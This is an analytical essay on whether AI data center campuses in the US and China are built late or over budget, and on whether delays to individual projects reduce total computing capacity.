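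At Prometheus, Meta has finished buildings faster than it can power them. Many are weatherproof tents, which go up quickly. In August 2026, an infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in one group of six, and the gas plant next to them was running at about 69% of its capacity. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete but had no connection to a working power plant. Epoch expected six of them to start operating around the end of November. The other six depend on a power plant due in the third quarter of 2028, so they may stand empty for nearly two years.

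Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin looks closer to schedule. In March 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson said the first phase was on track, with the southern buildings due to be complete and preparing for operation by late 2026. The first building was already running in April 2026, and Epoch expects the second to follow in February 2027, which is consistent with that schedule. The later phases can't be checked the same way because Microsoft replaced their original design with a nine-building plan. In 2025 Epoch forecast that the whole campus would be running by September 2027, but it now expects May 2028.

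### Denton and New Jersey

Two smaller campuses have more detailed records, and in both cases the developer was new to this kind of work. The first is in Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific is turning a bitcoin mine into a 260-megawatt AI campus for the cloud company CoreWeave. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces how its dates moved. In late 2024, Core Scientific planned to begin deliveries to CoreWeave, from Denton and other sites, by the middle of 2025. It narrowly met that date. The first 8 megawatts at Denton started running on 31 May, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

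The larger promise was 250 megawatts by the end of 2025, but Denton had 67 megawatts running by then. It reached 131 megawatts in March 2026 and 262 by early July. The conversion began in November 2024 and took 20 months instead of 14, a schedule overrun of 43%.

The six-month delay had several causes. Core Scientific expanded the project by 70 megawatts, which brought permitting problems, and had to redesign equipment when Nvidia's GB200 systems changed. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer also exploded. Summer rain and wind then kept contractors from pouring concrete and delayed work by 60 days, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). This series of setbacks resembles Kahneman and Tversky's description of a planner who ignores many small risks.

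Installing the chips was quick once the buildings were ready. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Denton had only a few racks in November 2025 and more than 16,000 AI chips by the end of December. Crews brought over 2,000 of them online in one day.

The other campus is in New Jersey, where the developer DataOne is building a 300-megawatt site for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it set out to deliver the 50-megawatt first phase in four months by using precast and prefabricated parts. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The shell went up quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer. In September an executive said the building was almost ready, but satellite images from mid-December showed crews still installing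 chillers for its second half. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that all 50 megawatts were ready in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months.

Measuring the 10 or 11 months against a four-month target probably exaggerates the overrun. The detailed targets from March 2025 were 25 megawatts by July and 50 by September, which gave the full phase about six months. Against that schedule it overran by 67% to 83%, rather than 150% to 175%. The first 25 megawatts came in October, three months late. Nebius also promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 and had about 25. Even so, Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that 10 or 11 months is very fast for the industry, and a more cautious developer might have promised a year and finished early.

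### Project Jupiter and Hyperion

Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, could be the first of these projects to run years late. Under the original public schedule, construction would start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. In June 2026 Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

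The problem is the gas supply. The developers first applied to run two on-site plants, each projected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for much stricter rules. State regulators found that one could emit as much as 521 tons and the other 388. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. On 15 May the federal energy regulator opened a full review, which made it impossible to finish the pipeline by the contracted date of 15 August. Oracle repeated its 2027 target less than a month later.

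Other trackers give earlier dates. Cleanview estimated that the first buildings would come online in mid-2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts completion at the end of 2028. But Epoch got its date by adding a year to the date on a stormwater permit, which doesn't cover the gas supply. SemiAnalysis sells such forecasts and has an incentive to make bold ones, but it based this one on the pipeline filings, so 2029 seems the best estimate unless Oracle finds another source of power. The buildings may well be finished before they have power. Construction was well advanced in June 2026, though no building had a complete roof.

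Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, by contrast, may be about two years ahead of an earlier forecast. In its essay on lead times, Epoch expected a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2025, Epoch was forecasting that a first phase would open in January 2028, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still gives that date. Epoch expects the first phase to have 1,632 megawatts of IT power, so it is no smaller than the cluster in the earlier forecast.

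Some of that gain may disappear, because Epoch assumes that all 1,632 megawatts will come online on the date Meta gave for the first phase, and big campuses normally open in stages. The physical signs are good so far. Two buildings had roofs by April 2026, and Epoch expected new power stations for the site to enter service in December 2026, a year before the chips need them.

### Has the cost grown?

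On 30 October 2025, OpenAI announced a Stargate campus of more than a gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan, in *Expanding Stargate to Michigan*. TechRepublic's *Michigan Secures ‘The Largest Economic Project in History’ From OpenAI, Oracle* gave the price as $7 billion. In April 2026 the developer, Related Digital, secured $16 billion of financing. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, treats the difference as an increase in the project's cost. Related Digital didn't answer questions about it.

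An increase from $7 billion to $16 billion would be a 129% overrun, larger than the average for nuclear plants, but the two figures may not cover the same things. A financing package can include interest, fees and reserves that a headline construction figure leaves out. The $7 billion also looks too low. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 1.4 gigawatts of facility power, so $7 billion is $5 billion per gigawatt, about half of what Cleanview gives for a typical "powered shell", a data center building without its chips. The $16 billion is $11.4 billion per gigawatt, which is close to typical. Both figures probably exclude the chips, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* estimates a total of $37.4 billion with them.

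The $16 billion for Saline Township is closer to a first budget than to a final cost, because a developer that has just closed its financing is roughly at the final investment decision. It won't be clear whether the campus exceeds that budget until it is finished, which Epoch expects in late 2028.

General inflation in construction explains little of the jump. Tolomia cites a forecast by the property firm JLL that the average cost of building a data center will rise 6% in 2026, to $11.3 million per megawatt. The article also gives an 80% rise in one year in the cost per square foot of American data centers, most of which can't be inflation either. AI buildings pack more power and cooling into each square foot, so a shift towards them raises the average even if no design becomes more expensive.

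Crusoe's gas-powered campuses raise a similar problem. Its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that they cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview contrasts this with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical shell, but the shell figure excludes generation, which a campus on the grid pays for through its electricity bills. Cooling and fit-out probably also account for much of the gap. Tolomia reports that facilities designed for AI can cost $20 million per megawatt ($20 billion per gigawatt) or more because of liquid cooling and dense power supply. Crusoe's figure may therefore be ordinary for an AI campus, and it can't be called an overrun because Lochmiller gave no earlier estimate to compare it with.

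Hyperion's budget has grown mostly because Meta enlarged the campus. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* lists it at $10 billion for 1.5 gigawatts, while Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* now gives more than $50 billion for 5 gigawatts of IT power. Cost per gigawatt rose by at least 50% if the original 1.5 gigawatts meant IT power, but the rise could be as little as 7% to 25% if it meant facility power. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta has also bought 1,400 acres next door for a second phase, though Epoch has found no concrete evidence that the site alone will reach 5 gigawatts.

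None of these campuses has both a budget from the time of its investment decision and a final cost for the same work, so any percentage given for AI campus budget overruns is, for now, a guess.

### Planned and actual durations

Schedules allow a rough comparison. Companies rarely disclose the date of their final investment decision, so the durations below are counted from the start of construction, except in New Jersey, where they are counted from the announcement.

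| Campus and milestone | Start | Planned | Actual or expected | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 | March 2025 | 12 months | 13 to 18 months | 8% to 50% |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | May 2024 | 24 months | About 29 months (estimate) | About 21% |
| Denton, about 250 MW | November 2024 | 14 months | 20 months | 43% |
| New Jersey, first 25 MW | March 2025 | 4 months | 7 months | 75% |
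| New Jersey, first 50 MW | March 2025 | 6 months | 10 to 11 months | 67% to 83% |
| Project Jupiter, first delivery | October 2025 | 21 months at most | At least 39 months (forecast) | At least 86% |
| Hyperion, first phase | December 2024 | 36 months | Not yet due | Unknown |
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | February 2024 | No target to compare | 25 months | Unknown |

The smaller sites have large percentage overruns mainly because their plans were short. A three-month delay is a 75% overrun on a four-month plan but only 8% on a three-year plan. Every finished milestone in the table came within about six months of its target, and Project Jupiter is the only campus here that anyone expects to be years late.

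The table can't give a base rate, because nobody chose these sites at random. Knuhtsen and colleagues picked Project Jupiter, Denton and New Jersey as examples of real delays, in an article arguing that most serious projects are on time. Cleanview wrote about Abilene to argue that Stargate is slower than its rivals. Epoch AI doesn't select for delay, and by September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI data centers*. But its entry rules exclude most projects that never start.

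A project can stall after breaking ground. WFMJ's *Michigan secures new data center, joining Lordstown in AI race* reported that Stargate's data center in Lordstown, Ohio, should be operational in 2026. In April 2026, Epoch saw some cleared land there but no large data center under construction, and Lordstown had banned future data centers.

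## If many data centers are late, is total capacity late too?

A late campus leaves the total supply of computing power short only if nothing else opens in its place. In 2026 several data firms estimated that 30 to 50% of the data centers or capacity due that year would be late, and news outlets reported the figures widely. The estimates seem roughly right for the projects on the firms' lists, but they are a poor guide to total capacity because the lists included projects that nobody was building and left out others that opened.

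### What the forecasts counted

The best-known estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), an energy research firm. In February 2026 it was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts that developers worldwide had announced since 2024, totaling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Sightline judged that 30 to 50% of that capacity was unlikely to open that year.

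Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that only 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction, while the other 11 showed no sign of it. A large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. At that pace, none of the 11 gigawatts would open by December, and 69% of the capacity would be late. Sightline therefore forecast less delay than its own construction count implied. Either it expected some extremely fast building, or it suspected that it had missed some sites.

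Data center additions could set a record in 2026 even at the pessimistic end of the forecast. If 30% to 50% of the 16 gigawatts are late, 8 to 11.2 gigawatts would open on time. Nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, so annual additions would grow by at least a third. Olivia Wang, who wrote the Sightline report, told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025.

Sightline has actual results for 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, so about 36% missed their original dates. These are shares of projects, although Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) presents the 26% as a share of capacity. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, so the share of capacity that was late may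 well be lower.

The claim became more dramatic as it spread. On 1 April, Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States, with 12 gigawatts due in 2026 and about 5 under construction. Within days other outlets reported that half of American data centers faced delay or cancellation, as Knuhtsen and colleagues recount. Sightline had found only nine cancellations, though that number is probably too low, since developers rarely announce them. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports Wang's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project has been abandoned.

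The *Financial Times* made a similar claim on 16 April, using data from SynMax, which monitors construction sites by satellite. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that almost 40% of American data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* gives the expected delay as more than three months.

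SynMax looks for cleared land and foundations and checks what it sees against permits, interviews and company statements. Its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) explains that it counts a project as late if construction is behind the opening date that the company gave investors or that SynMax's partner, IIR Energy, has on file. The 40% was therefore largely a forecast about projects that weren't yet due. OpenAI and Oracle, whose Texas campuses were among the examples, replied that they were on schedule. Three months is also a short delay for a megaproject. On a two-year plan it is a 12.5% overrun, less than the median British railway's 20%.

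PYMNTS adds that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not yet begun construction, but this is a warning sign only if most of them are slow to build. If openings are spread evenly over 2027 and each building takes 12 months, about 70% of the projects didn't need to have started by mid-April 2026. With an 18-month build, that share falls to about 20%.

### The objection about speculative projects

Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think these figures reflect bad lists rather than a stalled industry. Over the six months to June 2026, their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) build for themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that developers build and lease out.

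They mainly complain that other trackers take announcements at face value. The developer Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus whose first 300 megawatts would open in 2026. Satellite images show no work there, and the company has published no news since. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned to open 50 megawatts in Texas in 2026 as the first part of a 1.2-gigawatt campus, but some trackers list all 1.2 gigawatts for that year. If the first phase opens in 2027, those trackers will record 1.2 gigawatts of late capacity, 24 times the actual 50 megawatts.

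Other data support the point about announcements. The research firm GlobalData examined 583 projects announced in 2025. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 526 of them had not reached construction by June 2026. GlobalData considered only 31 of those 526 highly likely to go ahead.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts in the United States. The investment bank Jefferies found far more activity than Sightline too, if WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026) relays its numbers correctly:

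| United States, due in 2026 | Planned | Under construction | Share under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 12 GW | About 5 GW | 42% |
| Jefferies | 24 GW | 12 GW | 50% |

The two sources differ by more than a factor of two on how much capacity developers were building, yet both find that about half of the planned capacity was under construction. A forecaster can't work out from such a percentage how many gigawatts will open. Jefferies itself attributes part of the gap to lists that count the same capacity twice.

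SemiAnalysis's stable forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast can stay the same for six months because it was right or because the forecasters were slow to notice a problem, and we can't tell which until we see how much capacity is running at the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say they successfully predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, but in June they could only compare that prediction with CoreWeave's own target.

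All three firms sell competing products. SynMax sells a forecasting service called Vulcan, and SemiAnalysis sells a data center model to investors and equipment makers. Sightline renamed itself Currence in June 2026 and launched a paid product that scores whether announced projects are credible. In the announcement, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, Zou and Taylor write that roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built. Each firm gains customers if people believe that public dates are unreliable and that rival lists are worse than its own. They could all be right about the public dates, but their criticisms of one another deserve some suspicion.

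Repeated figures can also be mistaken for confirmation. Patrizio's article, published in late July under the Currence name, repeats Sightline's February figures of 16 gigawatts planned, 5 under construction and 30 to 50% late, so it doesn't show that the outlook stayed the same through the spring.

### What happened to one list of 168 projects

SynMax has published the most useful test so far, because it compares an old list with what later opened. On 8 September 2025, IIR Energy's records showed 168 projects, with 11 gigawatts, due online by 30 June 2026. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* gives the outcome:

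| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| On the September 2025 list | 11 |
| On the list and online on time | 5.5 |
| Added to the records later and online by June 2026 | 5.3 |
| Total online, as SynMax reports it | 10 |
| Total online, adding the two parts | 10.8 |

Half of the 11 gigawatts on the list was late. But the total capacity that came online was only 2 to 9% below 11 gigawatts, because projects that weren't on the list made up for nearly all of the late capacity.

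The published parts, 5.5 and 5.3 gigawatts, don't quite sum to the published total. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the unrounded parts would sum to at least 10.7 gigawatts, which rounds to 11. SynMax may have counted some projects in both groups, for instance if a campus on the list later gained a new building. The discrepancy is too small to change the result.

Less than ten months passed between the list and the deadline, and a large data center usually takes at least 12 months to build. Most of the missing projects were therefore probably already under construction in September 2025 but not yet recorded by IIR Energy. They would probably have opened whether or not the listed projects were late, so the test doesn't show that new projects replaced the late ones.

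On this reading, developers intended to open at least 16.3 gigawatts by June 2026, counting the 11 on the list and the 5.3 missing from it. They opened 10 to 10.8, a shortfall of at least a third. The true shortfall could be larger, because the test leaves out any project that was both late and missing from the list. The list came close to the actual total because its two errors, optimistic dates and missing projects, happened to be about the same size, and they may not cancel out again.

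If there were only enough transformers and electricians to open about 10 of the 16.3 gigawatts, some projects had to be late whatever their managers did.

SynMax also used the list to test whether satellites can identify late projects in advance. For 12 projects, with 2.2 gigawatts, the listed date was earlier than SynMax thought physically possible. Eleven of them were late, and the exception was a 30-megawatt site. For 100 projects, with 7.5 gigawatts, the listed date was earlier than SynMax's median forecast. These should include the first 12, since a date before the earliest forecast is also before the median. Of the 100, 66 were late, and dates in the group moved by an average of 192 days. By subtraction, roughly nine-tenths of the remaining 3.5 gigawatts must have opened on time.

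This is decent evidence that visible construction predicts opening dates better than announcements do, but it comes from a single list that SynMax chose and scored itself. SynMax also forecast when construction would end, then compared those forecasts with start-up dates, which vendors usually report only to the nearest quarter. SynMax argues that the two events happen close together, but finished buildings can stand for months without power, as some of Meta's do in Ohio.

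### When one project can replace another

Delays to individual projects can differ from delays to total capacity, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose manufacturers can supply electrical equipment for 10 gigawatts of data centers a year, and developers plan 20 gigawatts of sites that they hope to open this year. The capacity that opens is the smaller of the capacity of the sites that are ready and the capacity that the available equipment can support.

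| Situation | Sites ready | Equipment available | Capacity opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site is ready on time | 20 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 40% of sites are late | 12 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 60% of sites are late | 8 GW | 10 GW | 8 GW |
| Equipment makers are late | 20 GW | 7 GW | 7 GW |

These invented numbers show how half the projects could miss their dates every year without reducing the total. In the first row, half of the planned capacity can't open even though every developer does its job. Problems at individual sites reduce the total only when fewer than 10 gigawatts of sites are ready, but a delay at the equipment makers reduces it immediately.

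Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several large manufacturers of transformers and similar equipment have orders for the next three to four years, and that buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. If a developer drops out, the next buyer gets its place, and the equipment goes to another site. Most cancelled projects had never ordered any equipment, so cancelling them neither frees equipment for other sites nor reduces total capacity.

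A project that stalls late in construction reduces total capacity more than one that a county rejects at a zoning hearing, because the stalled project already has transformers, and perhaps chips, that no one else can use in the meantime. Lists that count both as "delayed or cancelled" don't show this difference.

Late projects also add to the following year's total. If some share of each year's planned capacity opens exactly a year late:

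- shortfall in that year's additions = share that is late × (1 − 1 ÷ growth factor of the plans)

If planned additions stay the same from year to year, there is no shortfall after the first year, because last year's late projects fill the gap. If planned additions double every year and half the capacity is a year late, actual additions are 25% below plan. Faster growth increases the shortfall, but even when plans double every year, it is only half the share of capacity that is late.

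All this assumes that projects are late for separate reasons. If 100 projects each have an independent 40% chance of being late, the number of late ones will nearly always be between 30 and 50. If one shared cause has a 40% chance of delaying all of them, the expected number is still 40, but either none or all 100 will be late. A forecaster who treats such projects as independent will be far too confident about the total.

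Developers can partly avoid some shared causes:

- **Grid connections.** Developers held up by the grid are planning their own gas plants, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).
- **Gas turbines.** So many developers want turbines that some have switched to engines, which they can get sooner but which pollute more, as Chacko (2026), in *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*, reports.
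- **Electrical parts.** Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers account for less than 10% of a data center's cost, but no site can open without them, according to the Bloomberg reporting quoted in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). Some American buyers have turned to Chinese manufacturers, Knuhtsen and colleagues say.

Skilled workers are harder to replace. Construction executives told the *Financial Times* that sites were short of electricians and pipe fitters. A rich developer can attract these workers with high wages and free housing, but they may leave another site, so one campus can finish on time by delaying another. Factory-built modules reduce the need for workers on site, so they are probably the better remedy for the industry as a whole.

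Local opposition is mostly a problem for single sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that developers often withdraw before a public vote and move to a friendlier county. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to pause new construction, but the places that passed such pauses had hardly any projects. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 megawatts planned. A ban in Texas or Virginia would affect total capacity much more.

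Customers can also make up for a late project by renting existing capacity, which doesn't add to the total. SynMax reports that Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips at xAI's Colossus 2 for about $920 million a month instead of waiting for new buildings. That leaves fewer of those chips for xAI. There is also little spare space to rent. The property firm CBRE put the vacancy rate in the main North American markets at only 1.4% in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). A replacement for a late building therefore has to come from another construction site.

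### Stopped projects and new capacity in late 2026

By October the warnings were about finance as well as power. The *Financial Times* reported that RegLayer, which tracks regulation, had counted at least 47 large American projects in 2026 that were late, withdrawn or refused approval, according to a Korean account of the article, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) says all 47 had "fallen through", which is too strong if some are only late.

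Other counts for the same year are very different. The first two rows below are from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, as reported by Fortune (2026) and by TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third is from the data firm Relae, as reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Counted by | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value | What it counted |
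|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter | At least 75 | Over $130 billion | Late or cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or late because of local opposition |
| Relae | Third quarter | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled after local opposition |
| RegLayer | January to mid-October | At least 47 | Not given | Large projects late, withdrawn or refused |

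Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven a year earlier, which suggests that the trouble is growing even though the table, read from top to bottom, seems to show it fading. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 with refusals or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Most projects that still need zoning approval wouldn't have opened for years, so these cancellations should have little effect on capacity in 2026 and more in 2028 and later.

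Analysts' forecasts of how much will open vary just as widely. Christian reports that Bernstein considers about 35% of planned sites feasible. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that 50 to 60% of planned capacity will come online in the next two years. Differences between the lists of planned projects the two firms started with could explain the entire gap.

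Trouble raising money is the shared cause most likely to delay many data centers at once. In one week of October, CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6%, and some bonds in the sector traded at distressed prices. Two other companies in the sector, SB Energy and Firmus Grid, postponed or suspended plans to sell shares to the public. If lenders lose confidence, many young cloud companies could run out of money at the same time, including those with well-run projects. The hyperscalers are less exposed because they have large revenues from other businesses, but they also rent capacity from these companies.

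With its third-quarter results, Microsoft disclosed that some capacity from outside suppliers would come late (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries*). It spent $45.2 billion on capital projects that quarter, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), though the delays may not be why it spent less. In the same quarter, it still added 24 data centers, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and revenue from its cloud service Azure grew by 48%.

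Totals for 2026 won't be available until after the year ends, but the partial figures show growth. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) reports that in late 2025, CBRE found that capacity under construction in North America had fallen by nearly 6% from a year earlier while supply grew by 36%. Such a fall can mean that builders finished projects faster than they started new ones. Vincent reports that by August 2026 construction was at a record and the main markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity.

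The outlook for 2027 is less certain. SynMax found in June that some projects due in the next few quarters were ahead of public expectations, but companies had pushed about 4.5 gigawatts back to late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the fourth quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months before they were due. Many of those due in the fourth quarter of 2027 had not cleared theirs by the same stage.

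## Does China's construction speed contradict the Western record?

Much of the evidence on overruns comes from Europe and North America. China's record only partly supports the argument that overruns come from institutions and working practices rather than from large projects as such, and that American companies could therefore expect much smaller ones by copying Chinese methods. Chinese roads and railways have kept to their schedules far better than Western ones but have gone over budget by about as much. China now builds a nuclear reactor in five or six years and has the world's longest high-speed rail network, but one of its largest AI campuses went up more slowly than its American rivals.

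### Ninety-five roads and railways

The best test is *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016). It uses planned and actual figures for 74 roads and 21 conventional railways that China built between 1984 and 2008, worth $52 billion in total. It compares these with projects in rich democracies, 806 for cost and 195 for schedule. Schedules are measured from when the main lenders approve a project, which is close to a final investment decision, and costs exclude inflation.

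| | China | Rich democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to build | 4.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Average schedule overrun | 5.9% | 42.7% |
| Median schedule overrun | 0% | 23% |
| Share of projects that were late | About half | About 70% |
| Average cost overrun | 30.6% | No significant difference |

Three-quarters of the Chinese projects went over budget, with a median overrun of 18.5%. The researchers call their cost comparison preliminary because they couldn't adjust for the size or date of the projects.

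The difference in schedules is large, and most of it arose after approval. Dividing the average durations by the average overruns implies fairly similar planned times, roughly 4.1 years in China and 4.8 years elsewhere. Chinese builders came much closer to meeting their schedules.

That was mainly true of roads, which were on time on average. The Chinese railways were 25% late, little better than the 28% average for the Department for Transport's railways. The Western schedule sample contains a larger share of railways, but giving the Chinese sample the same mix would raise its average delay to only about 9%.

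The data have two weaknesses. The Chinese figures come from World Bank and Asian Development Bank loan documents, and Ansar and colleagues think projects with such lenders probably did better than the average Chinese project. Two-thirds of the Western schedule sample comes from the Netherlands, the United States and Slovenia.

### Reactors, high-speed rail and power lines

More recent evidence is mostly about construction times. Chinese reactors took six years on average between 2012 and 2021, compared with about nine worldwide, according to the EIA. Two of the three reactors that joined a grid in 2025 were Zhangzhou 2 in China, which took 62 months, and Rajasthan 7 in India, which took 163, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Vogtle's Unit 3 took about 14 years.

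Chinese reactors have also avoided the rise in costs seen elsewhere. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since.

None of these figures measures whether projects finished on schedule, because they leave out the planned times. A low cost also doesn't imply a small overrun, since a cheap reactor can still exceed its budget.

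Ansar and colleagues had no systematic data on high-speed rail. They quote a 2014 news article saying that the 1,300-kilometre Beijing-to-Shanghai line finished well ahead of its five-year plan. The same article reported that China's first large passenger jet and some of its reactors were running late.

China also builds long power lines quickly. The ultra-high-voltage line from Changji, in the far west, to Guquan, in the east, is about 3,300 kilometres long. It took 44 months from the start of construction in January 2016 to the start of operation in September 2019. SunZia, a line about a quarter as long, took 33 months to build.

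Sanmen 1, in eastern China, was the world's first reactor of the design also used at Vogtle. Construction began in 2009, and commercial operation began in 2018, about five years late. The builders worked under the same government and had the same powers over land as on China's quick projects, but the design was new to them.

### Why Chinese projects finish quickly

Repetition probably explains much of how quickly China builds reactors. According to the EIA, it builds them in batches of six to ten and standardizes their design, licensing and construction. Nine of the 11 reactors that started construction worldwide in 2025 were Chinese, so experienced crews and suppliers there can move from one job to the next, while the American crews that finished Vogtle had no similar reactor to start on.

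Liu and colleagues attribute China's low reactor costs mainly to domestic supply chains. China first imported reactors and made only the simple parts itself, then gradually learned to make the complex ones. Some Chinese parts, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imports. But switching to domestic technology carelessly can raise costs. France's costs soared after it dropped a proven American design for a national one in the 1980s.

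The state also removes many of the risks that stop suppliers from investing. It gives its nuclear companies cheap loans and stable electricity prices. It approved 46 reactors between 2019 and 2024, and no project with that level of approval has ever been cancelled, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*. A factory that makes reactor parts can therefore count on years of orders.

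Ansar and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the roads and railways, concluding that officials and contractors gain from finishing quickly even when cost, quality, safety or public consultation suffers. If Chinese planners were simply less optimistic than Western ones, they should have forecast costs better as well, and they didn't. The researchers also describe the way China acquires land and resettles residents as heavy-handed.

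The argument about incentives is plausible, because a manager who can spend freely to meet a deadline tends to finish on time and over budget. The evidence on safety is weaker. The researchers point out that China had 18.8 road deaths per 100,000 people a year and Britain 2.9, and they blame poor road design and quality for much of this. But drivers, vehicles and emergency care also affect road deaths, and the comparison doesn't show that roads built quickly are more dangerous than those built slowly.

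### Were the projects worth building?

A project can be built quickly and on schedule and still not be useful. Ansar and colleagues compared forecast and actual traffic on 156 sections of road and rail. Traffic was only 5% below forecast on average, because large errors in both directions offset each other. About 65% of the routes fell short, by an average of 41%, while the other 35% exceeded their forecasts by an average of 61% and often became congested.

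One of the empty roads was the Yuanjiang–Mohei expressway in southern China. It cost 24% more than planned, carried 49% less traffic and charged tolls 53% below the forecast:

- revenue = 0.51 × 0.47, or about 24% of the forecast
- benefits ÷ costs = 1.10 × 0.24 ÷ 1.24, or about 0.2

A project needs a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1 to be worth its cost. Of the 65 projects with enough data, 55% fell below that when they opened. Some may have recovered later as traffic grew, so the final share could be lower.

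The researchers go much too far when they extend their results to the whole economy. They multiply China's total investment from 2000 to 2014, $29.1 trillion, by the average overrun of 30.6% and get $8.9 trillion of cost overruns. But the $29.1 trillion is what China actually spent, so it already includes the overruns. Even if every project overran by 30.6%, the excess would be $6.8 trillion of that total. The total also covers all other kinds of investment, and a sample of 95 roads and railways is very weak evidence about those.

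### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In late November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an AI supercomputer in the United States takes about three years from breaking ground, while in China "they can build a hospital in a weekend" (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). The time it takes to build a Chinese AI campus would be a better comparison than the time it takes to build a hospital.

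Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye's study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Milestone | Date | Months from land clearing | IT power in operation |
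|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | October 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| Building 1 running | June 2025 | 20 | 42 MW |
| Building 4 running | May 2026 | 31 | 87 MW |
| Building 5 running | August 2026 | 34 | 170 MW |
| Building 2 running (estimate) | December 2026 | 38 | 216 MW |

The fastest American campuses were quicker than Horinger at every stage. New Carlisle and Abilene each opened their first buildings after 16 months, and both passed a gigawatt of facility power in less time than Horinger needed to get a second building running. Horinger's buildings take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, while Abilene's took 12 to 18 months. Huawei's campus in Wuhu was faster than Horinger, taking an estimated 550 days for a similar building.

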